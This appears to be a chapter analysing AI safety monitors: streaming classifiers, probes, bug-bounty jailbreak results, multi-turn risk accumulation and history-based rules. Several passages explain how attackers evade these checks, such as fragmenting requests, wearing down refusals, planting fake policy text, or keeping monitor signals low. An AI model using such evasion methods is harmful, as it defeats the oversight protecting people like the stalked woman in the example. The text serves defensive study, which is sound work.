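The start of an answer is often ambiguous, which makes it hard to check. "First, put on gloves and open a window" could introduce advice on cleaning an oven or on doing something harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes how some early streaming tools ignored this ambiguity, using classifiers trained on complete answers and treating each fragment as though it were complete. The paper proposes training on fragments instead, and supplies 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses with a label on every token. Similarly, the 584,575 English training responses in *HaloGuard 2.0* include unsafe ones labelled token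 by token from the point where the harm begins.

Marking the point where an answer becomes unsafe takes a lot of work, and two careful people may well mark it differently. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids the problem by training a classifier to estimate, from the answer so far, how harmful the likely continuations are. This classifier missed fewer unsafe responses than a comparable one trained on marked boundaries, and more of its interventions came on time. But forecasting shares some of the weakness of a prompt check, because the operator may cut off an answer for something the model might never have written.

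Streaming checks are now also available outside the large American companies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open classifier that first labels the user's prompt and then labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Any operator can run it alongside its own model. But the most detailed public evidence on how well such checks resist attack comes from Anthropic.

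### From two classifiers to one

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. It used two classifiers trained on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. One classifier scored the prompt, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it, without access to the prompt.

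Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system designed to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. It reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% with the classifiers running. The system increased computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai.

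Using two separate classifiers left a vulnerability, because some answers mean very little without the question. "The second one, for about twenty minutes" might be about bread or a chemical reaction, and a classifier that sees only the output can't tell which. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this separation. Such attacks also make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack they tested and to 32.3% under another. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces performance less.

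Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It works in a loop:

1. Before the model starts, the classifier scores the prompt by itself.
2. The model writes a batch of tokens.
3. The classifier scores the prompt and the answer so far as one text.
4. If the score is over the threshold, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the model writes the next batch, and the classifier scores the longer text.

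The system keeps its computations on the earlier text in memory, so it does not have to reprocess the whole exchange each time. The classifier also needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the output as well. This made the safeguards about 50% more expensive, because the previous output classifier was a smaller model.

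### The cascade and the probe

To reduce the computing required, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first was about a third of the size of the second and could not refuse requests, so a false alarm used some extra computing but did not interrupt the user. The researchers could therefore make it very sensitive, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second classifier.

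If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute for each exchange it reads, the smaller one uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, and the larger one adds 0.1 on average because it reads only a tenth of them. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, as the paper reports, which made it the obvious place to save compute.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. A model normally uses its activations once and discards them. The probe reuses them:

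*p*ₜ = σ(*W*·*ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t* from every layer of the model. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list *W*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b* to get a raw score called a logit. The function σ turns the logit into a probability of harm, *p*ₜ, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training the probe means finding good values for *W* and *b*.

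A probe needs very little computation by the standards of language models. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, according to the paper. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a freak score, so the researchers smooth the scores during training by averaging over a sliding window. The best window was around 16 tokens:

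*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The smoothed score at any token is the mean of the logits for that token and the 15 before it. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2, the mean is about −1.4, which is a harm probability of 0.2. The 8 alone would mean near-certain harm. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

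Smoothing also delays detection. If an answer turns harmful and the logits jump from −2 to 4, the 16-token average does not rise above zero until the sixth harmful token. This delay hardly matters for a long recipe, but it could matter for Anna, whose street and house number would fit into about six tokens.

Training raised a further problem, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph, but one then becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's score for it towards 0.5 in both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by *e* raised to the power of its smoothed logit, so a token that scores 3 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −2. The shared paragraph scores low and has little effect on training, so the probe can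 keep rating it harmless. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer brings a large penalty, which suits a streaming system, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

In the final system the probe runs on every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system calls a separate exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

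*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The probe therefore gets slightly more than half of the weight. If its logit is 1 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.8, a probability of 0.31. If the classifier's logit is 3, the combined score is 1.9 and the probability is 0.87. Cunningham and colleagues combined the two because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers do. By itself, the probe let only about 1.4% of attacks succeed on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The 1.4% figure also slightly understates the probe's failures, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point, even after some harmful text had gone out.

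The software around the classifiers matters as much as the formulas, because the team found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks however good the classifier was. Anderson's second requirement in 1972 was that the system must always invoke the monitor. In a streaming system, this means invoking it for every batch of every answer on every product.

### Four systems under attack

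Anthropic compared the designs by paying outsiders to break them. Each participant got access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Maximum payments ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Language models graded the answers against a list of key facts for each question. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on at least six questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

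The four campaigns differed in size, so Cunningham and colleagues compare them mainly by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query submitted. They left out participants if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, because these people might have been using the free access for something else.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost of computing (first system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
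|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Not all of the savings come from the design. Between the second and third systems, for example, a newer and more efficiently run classifier by itself cut the cost to a third.

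Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the version of the two-classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier was added. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. At these rates, users would rarely notice refusals from any of these systems, although false alarms accumulate over many checks.

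### How strong is the evidence on robustness?

Thirteen vulnerabilities turned up in the first system and two in the second, but the first received three times as many queries. If the two systems were equally strong, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226 in 921 chance (about 25%) of turning up in the second. We would expect 3.7 there, and two or fewer would turn up about a quarter of the time by luck alone. These numbers are not enough to conclude that the exchange classifier is twice as robust, or even that it is better.

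The final system does somewhat better on the same test. If it were only as strong as the first, it would have one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Together, the three systems that score the output with its prompt had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first. A split at least that favourable would occur by luck about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence for the newer designs as a group, though pooling them after the results are in makes it look stronger than it is.

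These calculations also treat every query as an independent try, so they understate the uncertainty. A breakthrough by one gifted participant can account for several vulnerabilities, while thousands of queries from someone with no good ideas add to the total but test very little.

The systems also guarded three different models, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the 2025 work found that the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is. For the last two campaigns, they also replaced four of the eight questions, supplied sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that got answers to all eight questions. The extra help should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which would favour the newer systems in the comparison. Lower rewards for partial success could have had the opposite effect,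 by giving people less reason to report an attack that worked on only six questions.

The size of the classifiers is a more serious confound. The first system used a small model to read the output, while the second used a larger model that also saw the prompt. Either change could have produced the improvement, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The argument that some answers can only be understood alongside their questions is convincing by itself, but the figures of 13 and 2 do little to confirm it.

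Discovery times suggest the same conclusion but are even harder to interpret. Four jailbreaks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours, by one participant's estimate. The other vulnerability in that system must have taken at most 30 hours, because the paper reports that the longest time to a first discovery in any of the four systems was 30 hours, for the final system. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, less than in the exchange classifier, although both systems had the same rate of them per query.

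The fastest time is a particularly poor measure because it tends to fall as more people try. The quickest of 13 successes will usually be quicker than the only success in a smaller campaign, even if the systems are equally hard to break. Times for successful attacks also leave out everyone who failed. Total hours of effort per vulnerability would be a better measure. For the final system, that was about 1,736 hours for one vulnerability, but the paper gives no comparable total for the other three systems.

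Anderson's warning about hired attackers who fail also applies here. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak of the cascade that answered all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The campaigns don't show whether checking every output is better than deciding once. All four systems check the output while the model is writing it, so the campaigns compare ways of doing that, and none tested a system that checked only the prompt. The earlier drop from 86% to 4.4% is the difference between using no classifiers and using two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the output check either. The closest the paper comes to direct evidence is an observation that some attacks got past the prompt check but became detectable once the model began to answer.

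### Passing the check at every step

The benefit of repeated checks is easier to see on longer tasks. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same design, a probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic ran them on ExploitBench, a test in which a model works for up to 300 steps to build an exploit for a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. With nobody trying to evade them, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 steps.

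The purpose was offensive from the start, but in a typical long run the system allowed a good deal of work before it intervened. A check on the opening message alone would have missed many of these runs. However, the repeated check did not stop the early steps, which might already have been useful in a real attack.

Attackers also had more success with single answers than with long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for single answers within hours and for some multi-step work after about two more days. By launch, it still could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had some success with single answers but made only limited progress on longer work in one five-day effort, though it completed one demanding task with a different approach.

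If an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, his chance of passing all 20 checks in a 20-step task is 12%. Even a weak check then becomes a serious obstacle to long tasks, where Anthropic expects the most widespread abuse.

Multiplying the chances of passing each step assumes that the checks are independent and that the attacker loses something when he is caught. Both assumptions may fail. The checks are probably not independent, because whatever fools a classifier at one step may fool it again at the next. And if the attacker can repeat a failed step, getting through 20 steps with a 90% chance of passing each takes only about 22 attempts. In Anthropic's public bounty for a very similar set of safeguards, participants could not go back to an earlier point after a block. About 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. Anthropic's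 automated attacker could go back and had up to 400 turns, yet it completed only 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 under that model's usual safeguards. This suggests that the classifiers were hard to pass at many individual steps, and that Fable 5's resistance did not come only from small chances of being caught accumulating over many steps.

The UK result may also have more ordinary explanations. The institute had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, and it warned that the hours it needed do not measure how robust the safeguards are. Anthropic had also weighted the classifiers' training data towards long tasks, so the classifiers may be better at recognising those tasks. The finding fits the idea that requiring an attack to pass a check at every step protects more against long attacks than against single answers, but it comes from a few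 days of work that was still going on at launch.

Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described the safeguards as "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. He expected them to slow attackers down, but not to stop those with the time and resources to keep trying. Similarly, Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect, and it planned to repair them quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

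The next model, Fable 5.1, came out in September, also with a wide safety margin, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the UK institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release, so it could not repeat its comparison of single answers and long tasks before then.

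## The case for judging the conversation as a whole

An output check could run on all eight answers about Anna and correctly approve each one. The name of a running club is harmless by itself, and so is a list of streets where houses were sold in a given year. The harm comes from having all eight answers, and a check that receives one answer at a time cannot detect that. It needs a record of what the user has already received, however often it runs.

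Mishra and colleagues call this problem conversational risk accumulation. It occurs when a session breaks the policy and no turn reaches the turn threshold by itself, but a score that takes earlier turns into account reaches the session threshold.

Suppose a privacy classifier reads each of Anna's eight turns alone and gives them invented scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. When it also reads the earlier turns, the scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the threshold is 0.7 in both cases, the scores without history all stay below it. The scores with history cross it at turn 7, when the user asks which streets had house sales, and the system can still withhold the list.

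The definition depends on the operator's checks as much as on the conversation. If a better per-turn classifier scored the request for streets at 0.75, the session would no longer count as accumulated risk, even if the user asked the same questions. The last condition is also weak, because it allows any function of the history, including one that gives every conversation a score of 1. It becomes hard to meet only when the operator also limits how many harmless conversations the function may flag. That limit protects people like the parent new to town, who has good reasons to ask about schools and streets.

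Anna's case is an example of aggregation leakage. Mishra and colleagues list four other patterns. In fragmentation, a user breaks a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions and assembles the answers himself. In behavioural conditioning, he keeps reframing a refused request, perhaps as a hypothetical or as research, until the model complies. In intent drift, routine help moves by small steps towards something prohibited. In context poisoning, he plants text that looks like policy instructions, and the model relies on it in later answers.

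Some of these cases require the conversation history more than others. If a user keeps pressing until the model writes out a dangerous procedure, the final answer is dangerous by itself and a good output check should stop it, though the history might give an earlier warning. With fragmentation and aggregation leakage, there may be no single dangerous answer, so the case for judging the whole conversation is strongest there.

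### Access that depends on earlier access

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem long before chatbots. A market analyst at a financial firm reads confidential papers from the firm's corporate clients, and must not advise a company if he has inside knowledge of its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this code of practice into a rule a computer could apply. They grouped all files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A user may open a file if he has already opened something in the same dataset, or has opened nothing in that dataset's class.

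Suppose the firm holds data on one bank and two oil companies, and an analyst makes three requests:

1. He asks for Oil Company-A. He has opened nothing yet, so the system agrees.
2. He asks for Bank-A. Banks and oil companies are in different classes, so the system agrees again.
3. He asks for Oil Company-B. He already has information about its competitor, so the system refuses.

The system would give Oil Company-B's file to a colleague with the same job who started with that company, and would then refuse her Oil Company-A's file. Both analysts can choose freely at the start, but each choice narrows what they can choose later.

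A fixed list of permissions cannot reproduce this. In Brewer and Nash's example, an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over his work on one company. The firm needs to know which files she has already opened, but her permissions show only which ones she was allowed to open. The system therefore keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, and updates it whenever it grants access. Checking every request, as complete mediation requires, would not produce the right answer without this table.

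Brewer and Nash applied the rule to the person rather than to the program he was using. Otherwise, an analyst could evade it by opening Oil Company-A's data in one program and Oil Company-B's in another. A chatbot monitor that keeps a separate record for each session has the same weakness, because the user can get an empty record by starting a new session.

The table also records only what a user has read on that computer. If the analyst heard about Oil Company-B over lunch, the table has no entry for it. Likewise, a man who already knew where Anna's child goes to school could skip half his questions, and his conversation would look much more innocent than the original.

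Two users can also get around the rule together. One reads about Oil Company-A and copies what he learns into a Bank-A file, which the other, who has access to Oil Company-B, can read. Brewer and Nash prevented this by restricting where users could write, but a chatbot operator can't stop two people from comparing answers over the phone.

### Harmless questions that combine

The Chinese Wall works because somebody has labelled every file in advance, but nobody has labelled the facts about Anna, and the danger lies in what the user can infer from them. A closer match is a statistical database, which lets users ask for totals and averages about groups while keeping individual records secret. Lu, Li and colleagues write in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* that traditional access control cannot prevent users from combining past answers. The user is entitled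 to each answer, so access control would allow every request.

Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a small system of equations that shows how this happens. Put into words, a company has four employees, W, X, Y and Z, and keeps secret which of them have a certain illness. A user asks three questions:

- How many of W, X and Y are ill? One.
- How many of Y and Z are ill? One.
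- How many of X and Z are ill? One.

Any two of these answers don't determine whether any particular one of the four people is ill, but all three together determine it for everyone. Exactly one of Y and Z is ill, and exactly one of X and Z is ill, so X and Y are either both ill or both healthy. They can't both be ill, because exactly one of W, X and Y is ill. So X and Y are healthy, and W and Z are ill.

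An auditor is a program that looks for such combinations. It can work offline, examining old questions and answers to see whether someone has already learned a secret, or online, checking each new question against the earlier answers before answering it. In the example, an online auditor would refuse the third question, though it would have answered the same question if the user had asked it first.

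But refusing can give the secret away. Shmatikov's slides include an example in which a user learns that three secret numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, the user still wouldn't know which number it was or what the other two were. An answer would reveal all three numbers only if the largest were 5, because then all of them must be 5. The user can work this out, so he learns as much from the refusal as he would have from an answer.

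The solution in the slides is a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to answer from the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without using the true answer to the new question. The user could have predicted the decision, so it tells him nothing about the data. This auditor refuses more often. After giving out the sum, it would have to refuse to name the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because they might all be 5. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* also proposes an auditor whose refusals reveal nothing, for users who mix sums, maximums, minimums and other summary figures.

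Output checks have the advantage of examining the actual answer, but blocking only some answers can itself reveal information. Suppose a user trying to find out where Anna lives guesses streets one at a time, and the model replies that it has found nothing to connect her with Mill Lane, Church Road or Station Road. When he tries Orchard Street, the true answer contains her address, so the output check cuts it off. He now has good reason to think she lives there. A check that refused all such guesses, based on the conversation so far, would not have given him this clue.

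Database auditors have a big advantage over chatbot monitors because they have a complete list of the secrets and can calculate exactly what follows from a set of sums. A chatbot monitor has to estimate what somebody could conclude from eight paragraphs of prose and what they already knew.

### What a monitor of past steps can enforce

Even a monitor that makes no mistakes cannot enforce some policies. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that any mechanism that observes a system step by step, and halts it if the next step would break the policy, can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism has no information about future steps or about what the system would have done in other circumstances. A safety property here is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it.

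In one of his examples, a program may read files and may send messages, but may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor has two states:

- It starts in "no file read", where it allows every step. Reading a file moves it to "file read".
- In "file read", it allows every step except sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the monitor halts it.

Sending a message and reading a file are each fine alone. The monitor needs to store only one fact about the past to tell the forbidden order from the permitted one. The Chinese Wall is a rule of the same general kind, and Basin and colleagues (2012) give history-based access control as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce. An operator could write a similar rule for Anna: once a user has received a private person's school and the meeting place of her club, no later answer in that conversation may list streets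 in the area.

Information flow is not a safety property. An information flow policy limits what people can infer, which depends partly on what the system would have done if the secret had been different. In the example of the three numbers that add up to 15, the refusal revealed them only because the auditor would have answered if they had not all been equal, and no record of that one conversation contains this fact.

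"The user must not be able to work out where Anna lives" is an information-flow policy, so a monitor of past steps cannot enforce it exactly. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as the rule about streets. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow work this way, and that a stricter policy may forbid things the original allowed. Some false alarms therefore come from the stricter policy itself, and a more accurate classifier would not remove them. For example, the rule about streets would stop Anna's old friend even if the monitor recognised every fact correctly.

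Availability can also fall outside the class. If a policy requires that nobody is denied a resource forever, no finite record can prove a violation, since the system might still grant access at the next step. A rule that someone in distress must eventually get useful help is similar. A monitor can withhold a dangerous answer from that person, but it can't meet the rule just by withholding answers.

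Schneider's result is an upper limit, and a monitor may fail to enforce even a policy in the right class. It needs complete mediation, because a step that bypasses the monitor never enters the record, so an operator who wants to use history still has to check often. The monitor also needs a correct description of each event. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. Similarly, a chatbot can reveal a school by naming it, describing its uniform or giving a bus route that ends there, so a rule about schools is only as reliable as the software that detects when an answer reveals one.

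### Drift, accumulation and compliance

Mishra and colleagues base their monitor on scores instead of fixed rules. It runs alongside the ordinary per-turn checks and updates three signals after each turn.

Topic drift compares the current state of the conversation with the purpose the user gave at the start. The software turns a short text about each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The monitor halves the result, so the score runs from 0 if the lists point the same way to 1 if they point in opposite directions. Drift is weak evidence, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, because plenty of harmless conversations wander. The score also depends on how the user opens the conversation. If the man looking for Anna began by saying that he wanted to learn about people and places in the town, he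 would hardly drift at all.

To measure accumulated information, the monitor keeps a graph of the people, organisations and places that the model's answers have mentioned, and records the facts disclosed about each. For a person, the example list is name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each fact has a weight of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.35 according to its sensitivity, with public facts at the bottom and restricted ones at the top. The monitor adds up the weights of the facts disclosed so far, multiplies the sum by the square of the share of the list that they cover, and divides the result by the largest possible total. Because the share is squared, a nearly complete profile counts for much more than a few scattered facts.

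Suppose an operator treats Anna's name and employer as public (0.05 each), her role as internal (0.10), her schedule as confidential (0.20), and her home and contact details as restricted (0.35 each). The total is 1.10. Looking at Anna alone:

- After turn 1, her name and employer are out. The score is 0.10 × (2/6)² / 1.10, or about 0.01.
- After turn 3, the club's meeting place reveals part of her schedule. The score is 0.30 × (3/6)² / 1.10, or about 0.07.
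- After turn 8, her street is out as well. The score is 0.65 × (4/6)² / 1.10, or about 0.26.

The default warning level for this signal is 0.20, so the monitor would fire at turn 8. If the system holds the reply until the score is ready, it can still withhold the street. But the score does not change between turns 4 and 7, while the user is narrowing down the location, because a child's school, its catchment area and the year of a house move are not on the list. The operator has to decide in advance which facts matter, much as Brewer and Nash's firm had to sort its files.

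Growing compliance measures whether the model is refusing or hedging less than it did earlier. The software marks whether each reply contains a refusal or hedge, then fits a straight line through the marks from recent turns. A falling line suggests that the user is wearing the model down. Because the signal uses the trend instead of the level, it does not penalise a model that rarely refuses. However, it is slow. The default window is six turns, and Mishra and colleagues expect at least a full window to pass between the start of the decline and an alarm, which leaves very little time in an eight-turn conversation.

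The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. For illustration, take weights of 0.3 for drift, 0.5 for accumulated information and 0.2 for growing compliance, with an alarm at 0.6. Suppose the operator has added schools and house moves to the list of facts, and that the model attached a privacy warning to its early answers about Anna and later dropped it. The scores at two turns might then be:

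| | Drift (weight 0.3) | Accumulated information (0.5) | Growing compliance (0.2) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.15 |
| Turn 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.63 |

The alarm goes off at turn 7, and nearly two-thirds of the score comes from accumulated information. If the signal for accumulated information had been 0.7 instead of 0.8, the total would have been 0.58 and the alarm would not have gone off. The example simplifies the compliance signal by letting 0 stand for no change. In Mishra and colleagues' formula, a steady refusal rate scores 0.5, so a score of 0.4 would mean refusals were becoming more common. Their default weights are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, with a warning at 0.45.

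A weighted sum is easy to explain to a user or a regulator, but it treats the signals as separate, and a small drift may matter much more when the user is also building up a profile of somebody. Mishra and colleagues found that the sum ranked sessions little better than chance on their own benchmark, and they keep it mainly to show which signal contributed to an alarm. Their detector is a neural network with about 52,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny compared with a language model. At each turn, it takes in the three signals and five other figures, such as the length of the reply and the number of new names in it. It also carries forward a summary of earlier turns and produces a new risk score.

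Training this network raises the same problem that Cunningham and colleagues had with their probe, because each label covers a whole session and the opening of a harmful session may be innocent. To address this, the training gives later turns more weight. In an eight-turn session, an error on the last turn counts eight times as much as an error on the first.

An attacker who understands the signals can try to keep all of them low. He can stay on one subject, spread his questions over Anna's sister and neighbours, and occasionally ask for something the model is sure to refuse, so that the refusal rate doesn't fall. He can also space out his questions in a long conversation. To save memory, an operator may track only the riskiest names and those mentioned recently, and Mishra and colleagues warn that a short window could miss a person who comes up at turn 5 and again at turn 45. They do not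 know how much harder it is to evade three signals than one.

When the score crosses the threshold, they recommend that the system first warn the user and ask what they are trying to do. After that, it can ask for confirmation or a stronger sign-in, switch to a more cautious model, and end the session only if the risk persists. A mild first step suits this kind of evidence. An old friend of Anna's can answer the question in one sentence, while a stalker has to invent a story, though it may be a convincing one.

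### Rules about the order of events

In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) return to explicit rules of the kind Schneider studied. They object that most monitors leave the definition of a violation in a model's weights or a judge model's prompt, where nobody can inspect it. SpecGuard instead describes each turn with 15 yes-or-no facts. Six are about the user's message, such as whether it pursues a harmful objective or asks the model to continue. Seven are about the reply, such as whether it gives procedural detail or effectively refuses. The other two carry context forward from earlier turns.

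Ten rules then define the forbidden combinations. Four apply within a single turn and six to a pair of neighbouring turns. One of the latter concerns a user who states a harmful objective and then asks the model to go on:

**F**(harmful objective ∧ **X**(continuation ∧ useful reply))

**F** means "at some turn", **X** means "at the next turn" and ∧ means "and". A "useful reply" is one that has real substance, includes at least one kind of specific detail, and does not amount to a refusal.

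Suppose a user asks how to carry out an attack and the model refuses. The monitor moves from its starting state to a waiting state because the message had a harmful objective. The user then writes "carry on from where you were", which is an ordinary message when judged alone. If the model responds with a list of steps, the monitor moves to its final state, "violation". If the model refuses again or the user changes the subject, the monitor returns to its starting state.

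A user could exploit that reset by putting a harmless turn in between. This is why SpecGuard has the two context facts, one of which records that an earlier turn established the objective the user is now referring to. Rules can use that fact without linking every turn to every other turn.

Each of the ten rules requires a substantive reply, so none can fire on a user's message alone. A novelist who asks about poison and gets a refusal, for example, triggers no rule. The monitor therefore has to wait for the reply. In live use, SpecGuard holds the complete answer in a private buffer, checks it against all ten rules, and releases it only if none fires. This means the user doesn't see the words appear as the model writes them, which is the convenience that streaming checks were meant to preserve.

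When a rule fires, SpecGuard records the rule, the turns involved and the text behind each fact, so a reviewer can replay the decision. The monitor from Mishra and colleagues can issue a certificate listing which signals contributed most, but a reader can't check a neural network's score line by line. With the extracted facts held constant, adding the six two-turn rules to the other four caught 381 more attacks across three test sets and raised 20 more false alarms.

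Li and colleagues prove that their monitors carry out the written rules exactly, but the proof takes the 15 facts as given and does not guarantee that they are right. SpecGuard extracts them with 52 hand-written text matchers and six more that connect related pieces of text. If a user words a harmful objective in a way that no matcher recognises, the rule receives the wrong input and the monitor misses the objective, even though it has applied the rule correctly. Schneider's warning about hidden ways to send a message applies here almost unchanged.

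Rules like the one above would also do little to protect Anna. They need a message that pursues a concrete harmful objective, and the man looking for her never sends one. He has no refusal to work round, and asking for the school before the club would make little difference. A monitor would have to track how much he has collected, which a graph of disclosed facts can represent and a rule about neighbouring turns can't. The graph would help little against somebody who talked the model out of a refusal without collecting facts about anyone. An operator worried about both cases would need both kinds of monitor. Schneider's analysis suggests that they would combine easily, since two monitors running together enforce both policies.

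### Notes carried between conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This failure differs from the one in Anna's case, because the model may have the whole transcript and still respond less carefully at the end than it would have at the beginning. Giving the model more history does not fix this by itself. The operator also has to train the model to use the history well, or leave the judgement to a separate monitor.

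OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company updated its policies and training so that the model would recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. The company also introduced safety summaries, which carry information from one conversation to another.

A safety summary is a short, factual note about something in an earlier conversation that may matter for safety. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that he sees no point in going on, and on Thursday opens a new conversation to ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous. Thousands of worried parents ask the same question, but with a note from Monday, ChatGPT can recognise that this person may be at risk, leave out the harmful details and guide him towards support.

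A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes the notes. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to other people, and OpenAI says it uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It keeps them for a limited time, though it does not say how long, and does not use them to personalise ordinary chats. They are still stored records about people at very difficult moments, which raises privacy questions. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long the model should take it into account.

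SpecGuard blocks a reply that matches a rule, whereas a safety summary gives the model more information and leaves it to respond as it was trained to. This suits conversations with people in distress, because they need a good answer and, as Schneider's result implies, a monitor that can only block replies cannot provide one. But the protection then depends on the judgement of the model, which may not act on the summary.

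OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate difficult, high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reports these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The company does not give the baselines, so readers can tell little from these percentages about how safe the model now is. If they are relative improvements, a 50% gain could be a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, which leaves the model failing seven times in ten, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves it failing once in ten. The 16% gain, the smallest in the table, could be a rise from 80% to about 93%, which would leave little to improve. The figures are still good evidence that the changes helped on these tests, and that history can be useful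 both within and between conversations.

OpenAI also assessed the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score deserves some attention because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations. If a note records a novelist's research as her own intention, ChatGPT may treat her with suspicion the following week, and she may not know why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is weak evidence about the few people whose notes are wrong.

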